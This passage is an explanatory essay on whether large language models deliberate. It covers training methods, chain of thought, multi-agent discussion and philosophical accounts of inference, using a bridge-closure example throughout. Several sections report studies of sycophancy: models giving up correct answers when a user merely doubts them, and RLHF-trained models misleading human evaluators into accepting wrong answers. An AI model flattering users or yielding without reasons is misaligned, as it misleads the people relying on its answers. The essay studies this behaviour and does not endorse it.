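# Whether language models deliberate, and what their behaviour can show

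## The question and what is needed to follow it

Deliberation means weighing the considerations for and against each option in order to decide what to believe or do. Juries and committees do it, and so does a person choosing between two jobs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text with the same form: they set out arguments on both sides, answer objections and arrive at a recommendation. Researchers disagree about whether anything in these systems amounts to deliberation, and about how much the text can show either way.

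Suppose a town has an ageing road bridge, and a resident asks a model whether the council should close it to cars. The reply lists reasons for closure (the repair bill, the risk of a collapse) and reasons against it (a long detour, lost trade for the shops on the far bank), then recommends closing the bridge. The resident writes back that ambulances use it to reach the hospital. The model replies that it had given this important point too little weight, and now recommends keeping one lane open for emergency vehicles. If a neighbour had said all this, most people would assume she had weighed the reasons. Did the model deliberate, or did it only produce text that resembles deliberation?

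The change of view is probably the most persuasive part of the exchange, yet models also change their answers when nobody gives them a reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) put multiple-choice questions to four small open models and responded to every answer by expressing doubt and asking whether the model was sure. On a thousand questions, one of them, Qwen3-4B, gave up 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones when it had room for a long reply. With very short replies it corrected only 12.3%, so the longer text helped, and yielding to the user does not by itself explain the result. Still, the user had supplied no argument, so the model in the bridge example might also have revised its recommendation at the first sign of doubt, even without the point about ambulances. Nor did a concession always come with a changed answer. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80%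 of its long replies with a concession but abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. Results may well differ for larger models and open questions.

What deliberation is and how anyone could tell that it has taken place are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus, but a jeweller identifies it by its colour, weight and reaction to acid. A yellow metal can pass the colour test without being gold, and a gold ring is still gold when it is painted over. Similarly, a written concession may be a sign of deliberation without being part of it, and a model might deliberate without leaving a clear trace in its text.

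### How a language model comes to write reasons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next,

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

and the program picks a likely one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. After "To be or not to", in the example that Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give, the model might assign the highest probability to "be". Inside the model an operation called attention lets the numerical representation of each token draw on the other tokens in the text, with more weight on those that matter in the context.

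So the model's own list of pros and cons was part of the input for every word of its recommendation about the bridge. This does not show that the list affected the recommendation, because part of an input can have no effect on the output.

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's internal weights so that it better predicts each next token in a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. Such a large corpus includes a lot of human argument. People who list a plan's advantages tend to go on to its drawbacks, and people who hear a fair objection often call it a good point. Pre-training rewards a model for putting drawbacks and concessions where a human writer would have put them.

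The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on example prompts with good responses, and then usually on comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores responses accordingly, and developers adjust the language model until its responses score higher. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available data typically contain the prompt, the responses and a label marking the preferred one. Training with such labels favours responses that read as though somebody had weighed the matter, whatever process produced them.

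*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback raised human approval of answers without necessarily making them more correct, and that evaluators accepted more wrong answers as right. Raters seem to like agreement with the user, among other things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of the preferred response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model could learn from such data the rule of thumb that agreement is good, and pass it on to the language model.

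Human ratings may not be the main source of the habit, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and side with them, after each training stage in three families of open models, using three benchmarks for a total of nine comparisons. After training on example responses, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases. The dispute is partly about measurement, since a model may change its answer because the user's claim influenced it strongly or because it only weakly favoured its original answer. For the bridge example, it matters little which stage is responsible, because on either account a model can become likely to concede regardless of the objection's merits.

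Some developers reward balance directly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that favours responses closer to a set of written character traits, one of which includes the wish to "come across as thoughtful and fair". To test whether a response acknowledges opposing views, the company uses an automated check for statements with "however" and "although", among other things. The method is reasonable for Anthropic's aim of having Claude treat political camps evenly, but readers should bear in mind that Claude was trained to give balanced replies to contested questions.

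### Chains of thought and discussions between models

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer and that the user may or may not see. In the bridge example, it might run to several pages about load limits and detours before the answer begins. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so the extra text lets it do more. Millière and Buckner note that writing out steps lets a model solve serial problems that it could not solve in a single pass.

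Developers often train this ability with checkable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes a simple version. The model received mathematics, programming and logic problems and wrote its reasoning between two markers, followed by an answer. A fixed rule scored whether the answer was right and whether the format was correct, but not the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became frequent where the model went back over its work, although the rule did not specifically reward rechecking. Training reinforced whatever text tended to precede right answers, which is some evidence that the text helped on those problems.

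The bridge question has no answer key, so a rule of that kind cannot score it. For general questions, DeepSeek used a reward model in the final version of its system. Another language model, rather than human raters, supplied the preferences used to train that model. DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the closing summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A checkable reward therefore favours intermediate text that leads to correct results, while a preference reward favours a final reply that a judge likes. Neither reward depends on whether the considerations in the text determined the conclusion.

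They may still have done so. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that because pre-training rewards predicting tokens, the model does nothing else and so cannot reason. A training objective describes what developers selected for, but not how the trained model achieves it. Weighing the reasons might be an effective way to predict what a careful writer would say next, or to please a judge, but so might imitating the surface of careful writing. The history of training doesn't settle which of these a model does, so one has to examine the trained model.

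People often deliberate together, and researchers have built a counterpart for models. In a multi-agent discussion, several instances (running copies of one model, or of different ones) take turns adding to a transcript that they all receive. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, arranged models from three companies in groups of three. Each model first made its own estimate, for instance of the number of disks in a jar, with a short justification. The group then exchanged brief messages for up to ten rounds. On each turn, the model received its own estimate and justification and all the messages so far. The groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the separate estimates, but discussion did not improve accuracy in groups of copies of a single model.

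Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues call this procedure deliberation, and *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) applies the word to a protocol in which instances exchange labelled types of contribution in fixed phases. The word is a legitimate name for either arrangement, but it does not imply that any participant weighed anything. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), in which models argue a jury case from a film, remarks that researchers have not carefully tested whether models in such settings "actually deliberate".

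### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and evidence

A petrol car cannot run without fuel, so fuel is a necessary condition for running. It is not a sufficient condition, because a car with a full tank may still have a flat battery. Keeping a dog is a sufficient condition for keeping an animal, since anyone who keeps a dog keeps an animal, but it is not necessary, because some people keep cats instead. A dog lead beside somebody's front door is neither necessary nor sufficient for there being a dog in the house. Some owners leave the lead in the car, and some people keep the lead of a dog that has died. The lead is still evidence of a dog, because it is found more often in homes with dogs than in homes without them.

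How strong the evidence is depends on that difference. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose one home in three has a dog, and a lead hangs by the door in 90% of homes with dogs and 5% of the others. The odds of a dog start at 1 to 2. Seeing a lead multiplies them by 18, which gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. If people without dogs started hanging up leads as decoration, the multiplier would shrink towards 1 and a lead would be almost no evidence of a dog, even though dog owners had not changed their habits. Similarly, the value of a balanced list of reasons as evidence of deliberation depends on how often a model that had weighed nothing would produce one.

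These differences also affect what tests of a capacity can show. If deliberating requires some capacity, a model that lacks it does not deliberate, but a model that has it may still lack something else that deliberating requires. In practice, even the negative verdict needs care, because a test measures performance. Millière and Buckner point out that a system can pass for the wrong reasons, for instance because the test items were in its training data, and can fail because of a factor unrelated to the capacity.

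### Where the question comes from and why it matters

The question in its present form comes from Maurice Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* (August 2026). Flechtner had groups of five model instances discuss topics from citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary residents meet to work through a public issue, and compared the results with human data. One topic was a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, the benchmark study behind the paper, warns that high-quality discourse can mask "fundamentally different reasoning dynamics".

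Flechtner acknowledges that his main measure captures a behavioural signature, a pattern of output that we would expect from deliberation but that something else might also produce. He concludes that if models fail to produce even this signature under favourable conditions, there is no support for claims that they deliberate "in any richer epistemic sense". This leaves open what it would show if a model did produce the signature.

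He does not define the richer sense. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and the justification of belief, and the contrast with a mere signature suggests that the reasons themselves, taken together, settle the conclusion, rather than the text merely having the form of weighing. This reading leaves open other questions, such as whether the reasoner must recognise the reasons as reasons, or must stand by the conclusion afterwards. Whether language models deliberate in this sense may depend on the answers. Millière and Buckner find the case for reasoning in current models weak on philosophical accounts that require beliefs and a grasp of why the premises support the conclusion, and stronger on accounts that require only the right kind of structured processing.

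People already discuss public questions with language models, and their views shift when they do. In *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 participants in the United States discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models. The models influenced participants' views substantially, and the shifts tended to run in the same direction as those that earlier researchers had recorded among people who deliberated together. This is encouraging about the effects on users, but it does not settle whether the models deliberated, since a well-chosen reading list might shift views in the same way.

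The standing of a model's output in a decision depends on the answer. Flechtner distinguishes a tool, which supports people's reasoning while they judge what counts as a good reason, from an epistemic agent, whose contributions carry weight of their own. A councillor who treats the reply about the bridge as material for her own reasoning can measure the detour and telephone the ambulance service, and the reply may be very useful to her even if no weighing took place in the model. If she instead counts its recommendation as a considered opinion like those of her colleagues, she is relying on that weighing having taken place.

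## What deliberating requires of a single reasoner

A councillor who treats the model's advice about the bridge as a considered opinion relies on several things. The considerations have to be present in the model in some form (consideration). The recommendation has to vary with them (dependence), and to vary because of what they support (support). She may also expect the model to have taken them into account together (integration), to be open to new ones (revisability) and to stand by its conclusion (commitment). These are only candidate conditions for deliberating. People can meet any one of them without deliberating, and deliberating probably doesn't require all six.

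### Consideration and dependence

Suppose a clerk has to write the council's memo on the bridge. He decided months ago to recommend closure, because he lives beside the approach road and wants a quiet street. He sets out the repair bill, the risk of collapse, the detour and the lost trade fairly and in full, and then recommends closure. He meets the condition of consideration, because he has every consideration in mind and understands what each one means for the town. But he did not deliberate, because none of them influenced his recommendation.

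It is hard to see how a person could deliberate without considerations, or weigh a detour that nothing in her mind represents. But she need not think of the detour consciously. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies gives the example of a planned bike ride. You hear that it will rain and conclude that your friend will cancel, without calling to mind that she always cancels in the rain. People can attend to only a few thoughts at once, but more background knowledge than that can affect a conclusion. A model's written list may likewise leave out a consideration that mattered, just as the clerk's memo included considerations that did not.

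What the clerk lacks is dependence. If $C(R)$ is the conclusion that a reasoner reaches from a set of considerations $R$, dependence requires that

$$C(R) \neq C(R')$$

for at least some sets $R$ and $R'$. It does not require this of every pair. A councillor who finds the risk of collapse decisive will recommend closure even if somebody strikes the repair bill from the file, and she may still have weighed both. A harder case is a councillor whose party would have forced her to vote for closure if she had leaned the other way. Her vote was going to be the same whatever the file contained, yet she read it and made up her own mind. So dependence has to hold of the process that actually produced her conclusion, leaving aside pressure that never came into play. With that proviso it looks necessary.

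Dependence on considerations is not sufficient for deliberation, because a conclusion can depend on them by a fluke. Smithies borrows a case from the philosopher John Turri, in which a man called Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted. Through a malfunction in his brain, this belief directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The lettuce is not his reason for the forecast. The same problem can arise when the consideration is relevant. Suppose a councillor reads that ambulances use the bridge. The word "ambulances" reminds her of her father's last illness, and in her distress she votes to keep a lane open. The fact about ambulances supports her vote and also caused it, but she would have voted the same way if she had read about an ambulance museum on the far bank instead. The same would be true of a language model if the word "ambulance" pushed its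 recommendation towards an open lane regardless of what the sentence meant.

### Support and the taking condition

Support rules out flukes, because it requires the conclusion to vary with the considerations on account of what they support. Philosophers have mostly tried to explain that link through inference, the step from premises to a conclusion. (Engineers also call the running of a trained model "inference", but that usage settles nothing here.)

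Paul Boghossian proposed what he calls the taking condition: "Inferring necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion ..." McHugh and Way (2016) quote and dispute this condition in *Against the Taking Condition*. Boghossian introduces it with a habitually depressed man whose thought "I am having so much fun" causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought regularly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. Boghossian thinks this is because the man doesn't take the first to support the second. *Inference and Experience* raises the same worry about a mind that moves "blankly" from premises to conclusion, possibly unaware of any relation between them.

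In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris defends a version of the condition by asking when people deserve criticism. Most of us can tell from a face that someone is upset, without knowing what in the face told us. If we get this wrong, we don't deserve criticism for it, just as we don't for seeing an optical illusion. But we may fairly call someone hasty or biased for making a bad inference, because, Valaris argues, inference reflects the reasoner's own view of the evidence. He also describes a case in which that view is itself at fault. Tom believes that a demon marks people with spots and that they soon die. He sees such spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will die soon. The spots are actually a symptom of advanced disease, so the evidence supports Tom's conclusion, as he thinks it does, but his belief is still unjustified because it rests on a superstition.

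A language model would satisfy the taking condition only if something in it represented the considerations as supporting the recommendation, and this representation helped produce the recommendation. Writing "therefore" would not be enough. Even in people, McHugh and Way suggest, "so" may simply mark that the speaker is drawing an inference, without expressing a further thought about support. The thinker herself must also do the taking, not merely some process inside her, and it is unclear what that distinction would mean for a language model.

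An old puzzle by Lewis Carroll, published in 1895, makes trouble for the condition. Suppose a councillor reasons as follows:

1. The bridge may collapse.
2. If the bridge may collapse, the council should close it.
3. So the council should close it.

According to the taking condition, the reasoner must take (1) and (2) to support (3). Perhaps this is a further belief, (4), that (1) and (2) support (3). If (4) is another premise, she is now inferring (3) from (1), (2) and (4), so the condition applies again. She then needs a belief (5), that (1), (2) and (4) support (3), then a belief (6), and so on without end. But people draw conclusions without having infinitely many premises in mind.

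Justification leads to a similar regress. If a belief about support has to be justified before it can justify an inference, and only another inference can justify it, no inference can get started. Boghossian later answered this by treating taking as an intuition, a conscious impression of support that can justify a belief without needing justification itself. But as he had pointed out earlier, a thinker who has the intuition that P supports Q, and believes P, still has to get to Q, and that step looks like an inference too. He replies with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. He says the intention guides the stroke without any reasoning. Smithies objects that the player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left, and that combining this belief with the conditional intention is a very quick inference.

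Boghossian concludes that inference is basic and cannot be analysed into simpler parts. Wright (2012) thinks that the taking condition should go. Valaris keeps it but gives up the idea that reasoners follow rules. On his account, accepting a statement means ruling out the possibilities in which it is false, so the councillor thinks about the bridge and never about a rule of logic. A model would then need to represent different ways things might be in the town and rule some out on the basis of what it had already accepted.

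Other objections concern reasoners who seem to infer without thinking about support. McHugh and Way point out that children and animals appear to reason although they probably lack the concept of a reason. In Smithies's chapter, a toddler hears the front door and says "Dada!", and a dog in the same position fetches a ball to play with. An adult goes to bed wondering whether her friend will cancel the bike ride and wakes up knowing that she will. Boghossian can deny that these are inferences, but then he must explain how else the toddler knows who is at the door. His main argument is that we hold people responsible for their reasoning, which we don't do with toddlers. Smithies replies that we don't hold toddlers responsible for their actions either, and they still act for reasons.

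The taking condition doesn't even exclude flukes, as Boghossian acknowledges. In Smithies's example, the depressed man takes his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and this state causes, by mere association, the belief that he is the King of Spain. This is not an inference. If the same association produced the belief about suffering instead, the man would satisfy the condition but still not have inferred anything. Inference therefore also requires the right kind of causal link, which the condition does not specify.

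These arguments do not rule out weaker requirements. McHugh and Way are open to the view that a person cannot infer a conclusion from premises she judges not to support it. It would be very odd, for example, to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass an exam while thinking that horoscopes are no evidence about exams. A model would break even this weaker rule if it recommended closure while representing its reasons as irrelevant, but not if it represented nothing about whether they support closure. If the objections to the taking condition are right that no reasoner can satisfy its strong form, a model's failure to satisfy it does not set the model apart from people.

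### Rules, similarity and statistical prediction

Other philosophers try to say what the right causal link is. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) begin with inferences that people make without noticing. They cite an experiment in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that people did not consciously see it, and q came to them more readily. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p did not come more readily, although the first sentence had mentioned both. People therefore seem to make the valid inference automatically, but not the invalid one.

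Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, quote their definition, which has three clauses. A transition from one mental state to another is an inference when

- (i) both states are discursive, meaning that they have parts, as a sentence has words;
- (ii) the architecture of the mind contains a rule, and the first state fits the "if" part of the rule and the second state the "then" part because of how the two states are structured;
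- (iii) no other factor intervenes to bring about the transition.

The rule has to ignore subject matter, so "from *p* and *if p then q*, move to *q*" qualifies but "from *rain*, move to *wet streets*" does not. A rule counts as built into a mind if all the mind's transitions within the rule's scope would conform to it if the mind made no errors, even if they seldom do in practice. It doesn't have to be a good rule. The thinker also doesn't have to represent that her premises support her conclusion. If she is disposed to endorse the step, she makes a rich inferential transition, which is the account's version of explicit taking.

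To infer in this sense, a language model would need internal states with sentence-like parts and a general rule that operates on those parts. A model that had only learnt that talk of cracks tends to precede talk of closure would not qualify. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that models of this design do not handle variables such as *p* in the required way and are only moderately good at recombining parts. This is some evidence against bare inferential transitions in language models, though newer models may differ. The account also suits the individual steps of a deliberation better than the weighing itself, because weighing a long detour against the risk of a collapse isn't an application of a logical rule.

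Cameron Buckner (the Buckner of Millière and Buckner) requires much less. Gottlieb and colleagues illustrate his account with lions that have learnt to hunt giraffes. A giraffe's kick is dangerous, but a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness judges that the present scene resembles earlier successful hunts, and acts on that judgement. For Buckner this is already a rational inference. In a variation of the example, a storm has left slightly too little sand to trap the giraffe's legs. The lioness cannot see the difference, and the giraffe kicks her in the head. Gottlieb and colleagues add this case to show that she still made an inference, though a bad one.

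On Buckner's account, a language model would have to sort situations by learnt similarity and let the context change what a cue means. It might treat the closure as another case of cutting people off from a vital service, and stop doing so on learning that each bank has a hospital. Current models are more likely to satisfy this account than the others, partly because it requires neither thoughts about support nor logical rules. Buckner also regards inference as a refined form of association, so he could say that models infer while accepting much of Gottlieb and colleagues' conclusion that language models think only by association, if they think at all.

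Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would prefer to drop the word "reasoning" for language models altogether. Definitions of reasoning, he observes, usually mention thinking in a logical and systematic way, whereas researchers tend to apply the word to a format of output, the chain of thought. He proposes to call what models do inference, in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample, which in machine learning usually means prediction. His argument treats the model as a Markov kernel $\kappa_\theta$, a function that assigns to each text $x$ a probability distribution over the next token. Logical behaviour would then show up as two kinds of stability. First, if $t$ is a change to the text that preserves its logic, the prediction should hardly move:

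$$V_T\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \leq \epsilon_T,$$

where $V_T$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. Second, where a rule $r$ leads from $x$ to $y$, the model should nearly always produce $y$:

$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \geq 1 - \delta_r.$$

Training does not force $\epsilon_T$ or $\delta_r$ to be small. Højer says that when they are small, the model is reproducing regularities in its data. He concludes that the model predicts under uncertainty and does not reason.

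His measures are useful because they separate sensitivity to reasons from sensitivity to wording, but his conclusion is less secure. A computer that proves theorems by explicit rules also fits the description of a Markov process, since it has finitely many states and moves from each to the next, and nobody would infer from this that it ignores logic. People also choose differently when the same options are worded differently. His appeal to what training rewards comes close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. In addition, $\delta_r$ doesn't apply to the bridge question, because no rule of logic fixes the right answer. A model could weigh the considerations well or badly without breaking any rule.

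### Integration, revisability and the expert

Inference as these accounts describe it can run from a single premise, but weighing needs at least two considerations. Integration concerns how they combine. Let $x_i$ be 1 if consideration $i$ holds and 0 if it does not, and score the case for closing the bridge as

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j .$$

A reasoner can give each consideration a fixed weight or let the weight of one depend on another. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close a bridge. The fact that ambulances use the bridge counts −5 towards closure, and the fact that the hospital is opening an ambulance station on the far bank counts 0 by itself. If both are true, the station removes the objection, so the combination adds 5 and the total is 0. A reasoner who only added up fixed weights could not represent this, because the station would have to count in favour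 of closure even in a town where no ambulance had ever used the bridge.

Integration is not sufficient for deliberation, since a spreadsheet can calculate $S$, interactions included, without deliberating. Probably no human deliberation has ever integrated every relevant consideration. A juror who forgets one witness while thinking hard about the other nine has still deliberated, though badly. A juror who let each item settle the matter until the next one replaced it would more clearly fail to deliberate, because she would never have weighed one consideration against another. Some integration therefore seems necessary, and how much is a matter of degree.

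A man who always agrees with the last speaker meets the requirement of revisability, but in a worthless way, because he changes his mind whether or not he has been given a reason. Some models in *Room to Reconsider* behaved rather like him, giving up right answers when a user merely expressed doubt. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a better kind of responsiveness. If you learnt that bananas are really red and that you had been the victim of an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that a banana must be yellow. They argue that a mere association between two thoughts does not respond to evidence in this way, and weakens only when the two stop occurring together or through other forms of conditioning.

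But people can deliberate and then close the matter for good. A juror may weigh the evidence carefully, give her verdict and refuse ever to reconsider it. She still deliberated. A new fact had to be able to affect her verdict while she was deliberating, but this is just the dependence condition applied to considerations that arrive late. Revisability would be a separate condition only if a conclusion had to stay open after deliberation ended, and ordinary usage does not seem to require that.

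A structural engineer with thirty years of practice walks under the bridge, sees the cracks and says at once that it must close. Her verdict depends on what the cracks indicate about the structure. It would be different for a newer bridge or one with lighter traffic. She would put her name to it, but would withdraw it if someone showed her that the cracks were only in the cladding. She seems to meet all six conditions, but she did not deliberate, because the question was never open for her. Smithies draws a similar contrast between a juror who actively assesses the evidence on both sides and a person who suddenly realises the answer.

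Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that people often respond to reasons without deliberating. McHugh and Way cite them for the idea that, in inference, the fact that the premises support the conclusion can itself cause the belief. If the engineer reasons this way, she does not need to think that the cracks are a reason. Long practice has trained her so that cracks of this sort lead her to this verdict because they are good evidence for it. A language model would satisfy the account if training had done the same for it, so that its output depended on the support itself and not on something that merely accompanies it. The model might do this in a single step, without writing a list.

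If the engineer isn't deliberating, the six conditions are not jointly sufficient, and we need to add that the reasoner compares the options while they are still open. One could reply that she did weigh the evidence, only fast and unconsciously, in which case deliberation and expert judgement differ by degree. Either way, every deliberation must include steps that are not themselves deliberation. McHugh and Way similarly argue that if every act needed prior reasoning, nobody could ever begin to act, because reasoning is itself an act. A person weighing up the bridge turns from the repair bill to the detour without first deliberating about what to think of next. So the fact that each step in a language model is automatic does not by itself show that the whole process isn't deliberation.

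### Whether the conclusion must be the reasoner's own

Commitment is not sufficient for deliberation. A woman who chooses between two jobs by tossing a coin, then signs the contract, has committed herself to a choice she never weighed. Whether commitment is necessary depends on what it means. Suppose a lighthouse keeper spends an evening working out whether to retire and concludes that she should. She tells nobody, and nobody will ever ask for her reasons. If commitment means answering to other people, she deliberated without it. She still deliberated even if her memory is failing and she has forgotten her conclusion by morning. Language models are often in a similar position, because they keep nothing from one conversation to the next unless developers give them some form of memory.

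A single reasoner can still have a thinner kind of commitment. According to McHugh and Way, someone who infers a conclusion from a premise can defend doing so only if the premise supports the conclusion. If the keeper adds up her pension wrongly, her conclusion is open to criticism even if she is alone on her rock, because she has gone wrong by her own standards. Anything that infers has this commitment, so a model that met the support condition would have it too.

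Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, asks for a good deal more. His subject is moral responsibility, and he argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems (the attention-based design behind most language models) have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
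5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A mental state has intentionality if it is about something, and the intentionality is intrinsic if the state means something to whoever has it. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to us. Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment, and only the deceiver is open to blame.

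The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Keshet argues that models learn statistical relations between tokens and have no access to what the tokens refer to, and that models with images or sound still rely mainly on text. The program also draws each token at random from a distribution, and random selection does not amount to authorship. Reasoning models may produce several lines of thought and keep the most consistent one, but they select it by likelihood or an external score rather than by recognising reasons as reasons. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, and on Keshet's view it can neither reconcile the two positions nor treat either as binding.

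Some of Keshet's argument is weaker than it looks. Developers can remove the randomness by setting a model to always output the most probable token, but the question of commitment remains. Even with sampling, the random choice is only among candidate tokens, and the considerations may have determined how probable each one was. Keshet also states that sampling plays no part in training, which is untrue of models trained by reinforcement learning, where developers score texts sampled from the model. The claim about promises needs testing, because people also contradict themselves from one day to the next, and what matters is how they respond when someone shows them both statements. The argument about meaning is harder to answer because it depends on whether anything in a model is meaningful to the model, and philosophers disagree about what would settle that.

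Many compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if everything has a cause, do not ask for intrinsic meaning. They ask whether an agent responds to reasons. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, applies this view to current models. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A system has thoughts if its internal states play the causal roles that thoughts play in people, whatever the system is made of.
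2. Weak responsiveness to reasons is enough. The system must have a mechanism that would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise in at least some alternative situation, and would act on it there.
3. Current models have to be helpful, honest and harmless. These aims often conflict and no fixed rule can settle every conflict, so a model must judge in context which considerations matter more.
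4. So current models arguably respond to reasons to some extent.

Her example for the third step is a friend's mediocre novel. Nobody can be both a completely honest critic and a helpful friend, so anyone commenting on the novel must compromise. Models produce such compromises too, but they may be imitating the many tactful reviews in their training data rather than weighing honesty against kindness. The second step raises a similar problem. It is easy to find a situation in which a model's answer changes, but hard to show that the model recognised a reason there and didn't merely react to a word.

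Keshet accepts that deliberation requires responsiveness to reasons, but argues that models lack it because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by their causal roles, will answer that a statistical mechanism might also respond to reasons, just as a mechanism made of nerve cells can. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That is correct, but functionalists usually also care about the causal organisation between inputs and outputs. Keshet and Sekatskaya are closer on ownership than they first appear, because Sekatskaya reserves full agency for future systems with a continuous memory and a stable character. She therefore does not claim that a current model stands by its conclusions as the engineer stands by hers.

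### What the accounts share and what divides them

All these accounts agree on the core of the first three conditions. The considerations must be present in the reasoner in some form, and the conclusion must depend on them, not by accident. Even Buckner's lioness has to respond to the sand because of what sand does to giraffes. Keshet's complaint about models is partly that they lack this responsiveness. The accounts disagree about what makes the dependence more than an accident: a thought about support, a logical rule, a learnt similarity, or the fact of support itself.

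The accounts of inference are less specific about integration, openness to evidence and commitment. Weighing implies some integration, but none of the accounts specifies how much. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat openness to evidence as a mark of inference, but it is not part of the taking condition. Any inference involves commitment in the thin sense, and only those who tie deliberation to authorship, as Keshet does, need the stronger kind. A model could therefore count as weighing the case for closing the bridge under Buckner's account but not under Boghossian's, even if its reply to the resident was word for word the same.

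## What deliberating together requires, and how it is measured

How well a group deliberates depends partly on how its members' thinking combines, which a study of one member at a time would miss. A person can deliberate about her own retirement without talking to anyone, but a town council deciding the future of a bridge needs its members to share what they know. If the only member who knows that ambulances use the bridge keeps quiet, the council will have reasoned badly, even if all the others weigh the matter carefully.

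### Deliberative reason and meta-consensus

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) look for a quality in groups that they call deliberative reason, which has two features, consistency and integration. A group is consistent when its members share a framework for understanding the issue. Members who agree on what to do then also agree on the considerations behind it, and the framework explains any disagreement. A group achieves integration when it takes all the relevant considerations into account in forming preferences, with the members deciding through discussion which ones are relevant. Integration is harder for a group than for one person because each member also has to take in the considerations that others raise.

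Drug policy is one of their illustrations. Some people see addiction mainly as an illness, and others stress the profits dealers make from it. If the group reasons well, support for treatment and decriminalisation should roughly match support for the first view, and support for penalties and incentives should roughly match support for the second. The members need not agree on which view is right.

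They also imagine a group in which a trusted environmentalist speaks up for nuclear power. This surprises the others, who had assumed that environmentalists oppose it because of its risks. She explains that she now thinks climate change is the greater danger and that nuclear power would help to avert it. The group then has to reconsider the risks, or its trust in her. Any members who still think reactors are more dangerous than a warmer climate will go on opposing nuclear power, but everyone now agrees that the question depends on how the two risks compare. The more differently two members judge the risks, the further apart they should be on the policy.

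Political scientists call this kind of agreement meta-consensus: people agree on which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, though they may continue to disagree about what to do. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, describes three forms that Niemeyer and Dryzek distinguished: agreement on which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible, and which options are open. Council members might agree that safety and trade both matter but still reject each other's figures. They could also reach consensus without meta-consensus if they all voted to close the bridge, half to save money and half because they expected an expensive new one.

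Niemeyer and colleagues distinguish deliberative reason, the pattern in what a group's members think after they have talked, from deliberative *reasoning*, the process that ought to produce that pattern. They observe the pattern directly and infer the process from it. They acknowledge that the pattern can also arise without an organised discussion, because people may come to share a framework through everyday politics. Two of their groups already scored 0.53, on a scale that ends at 1, before they first met. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a group has deliberated, and the researchers rely mainly on how much the score changes.

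### Why it matters that the participants differ

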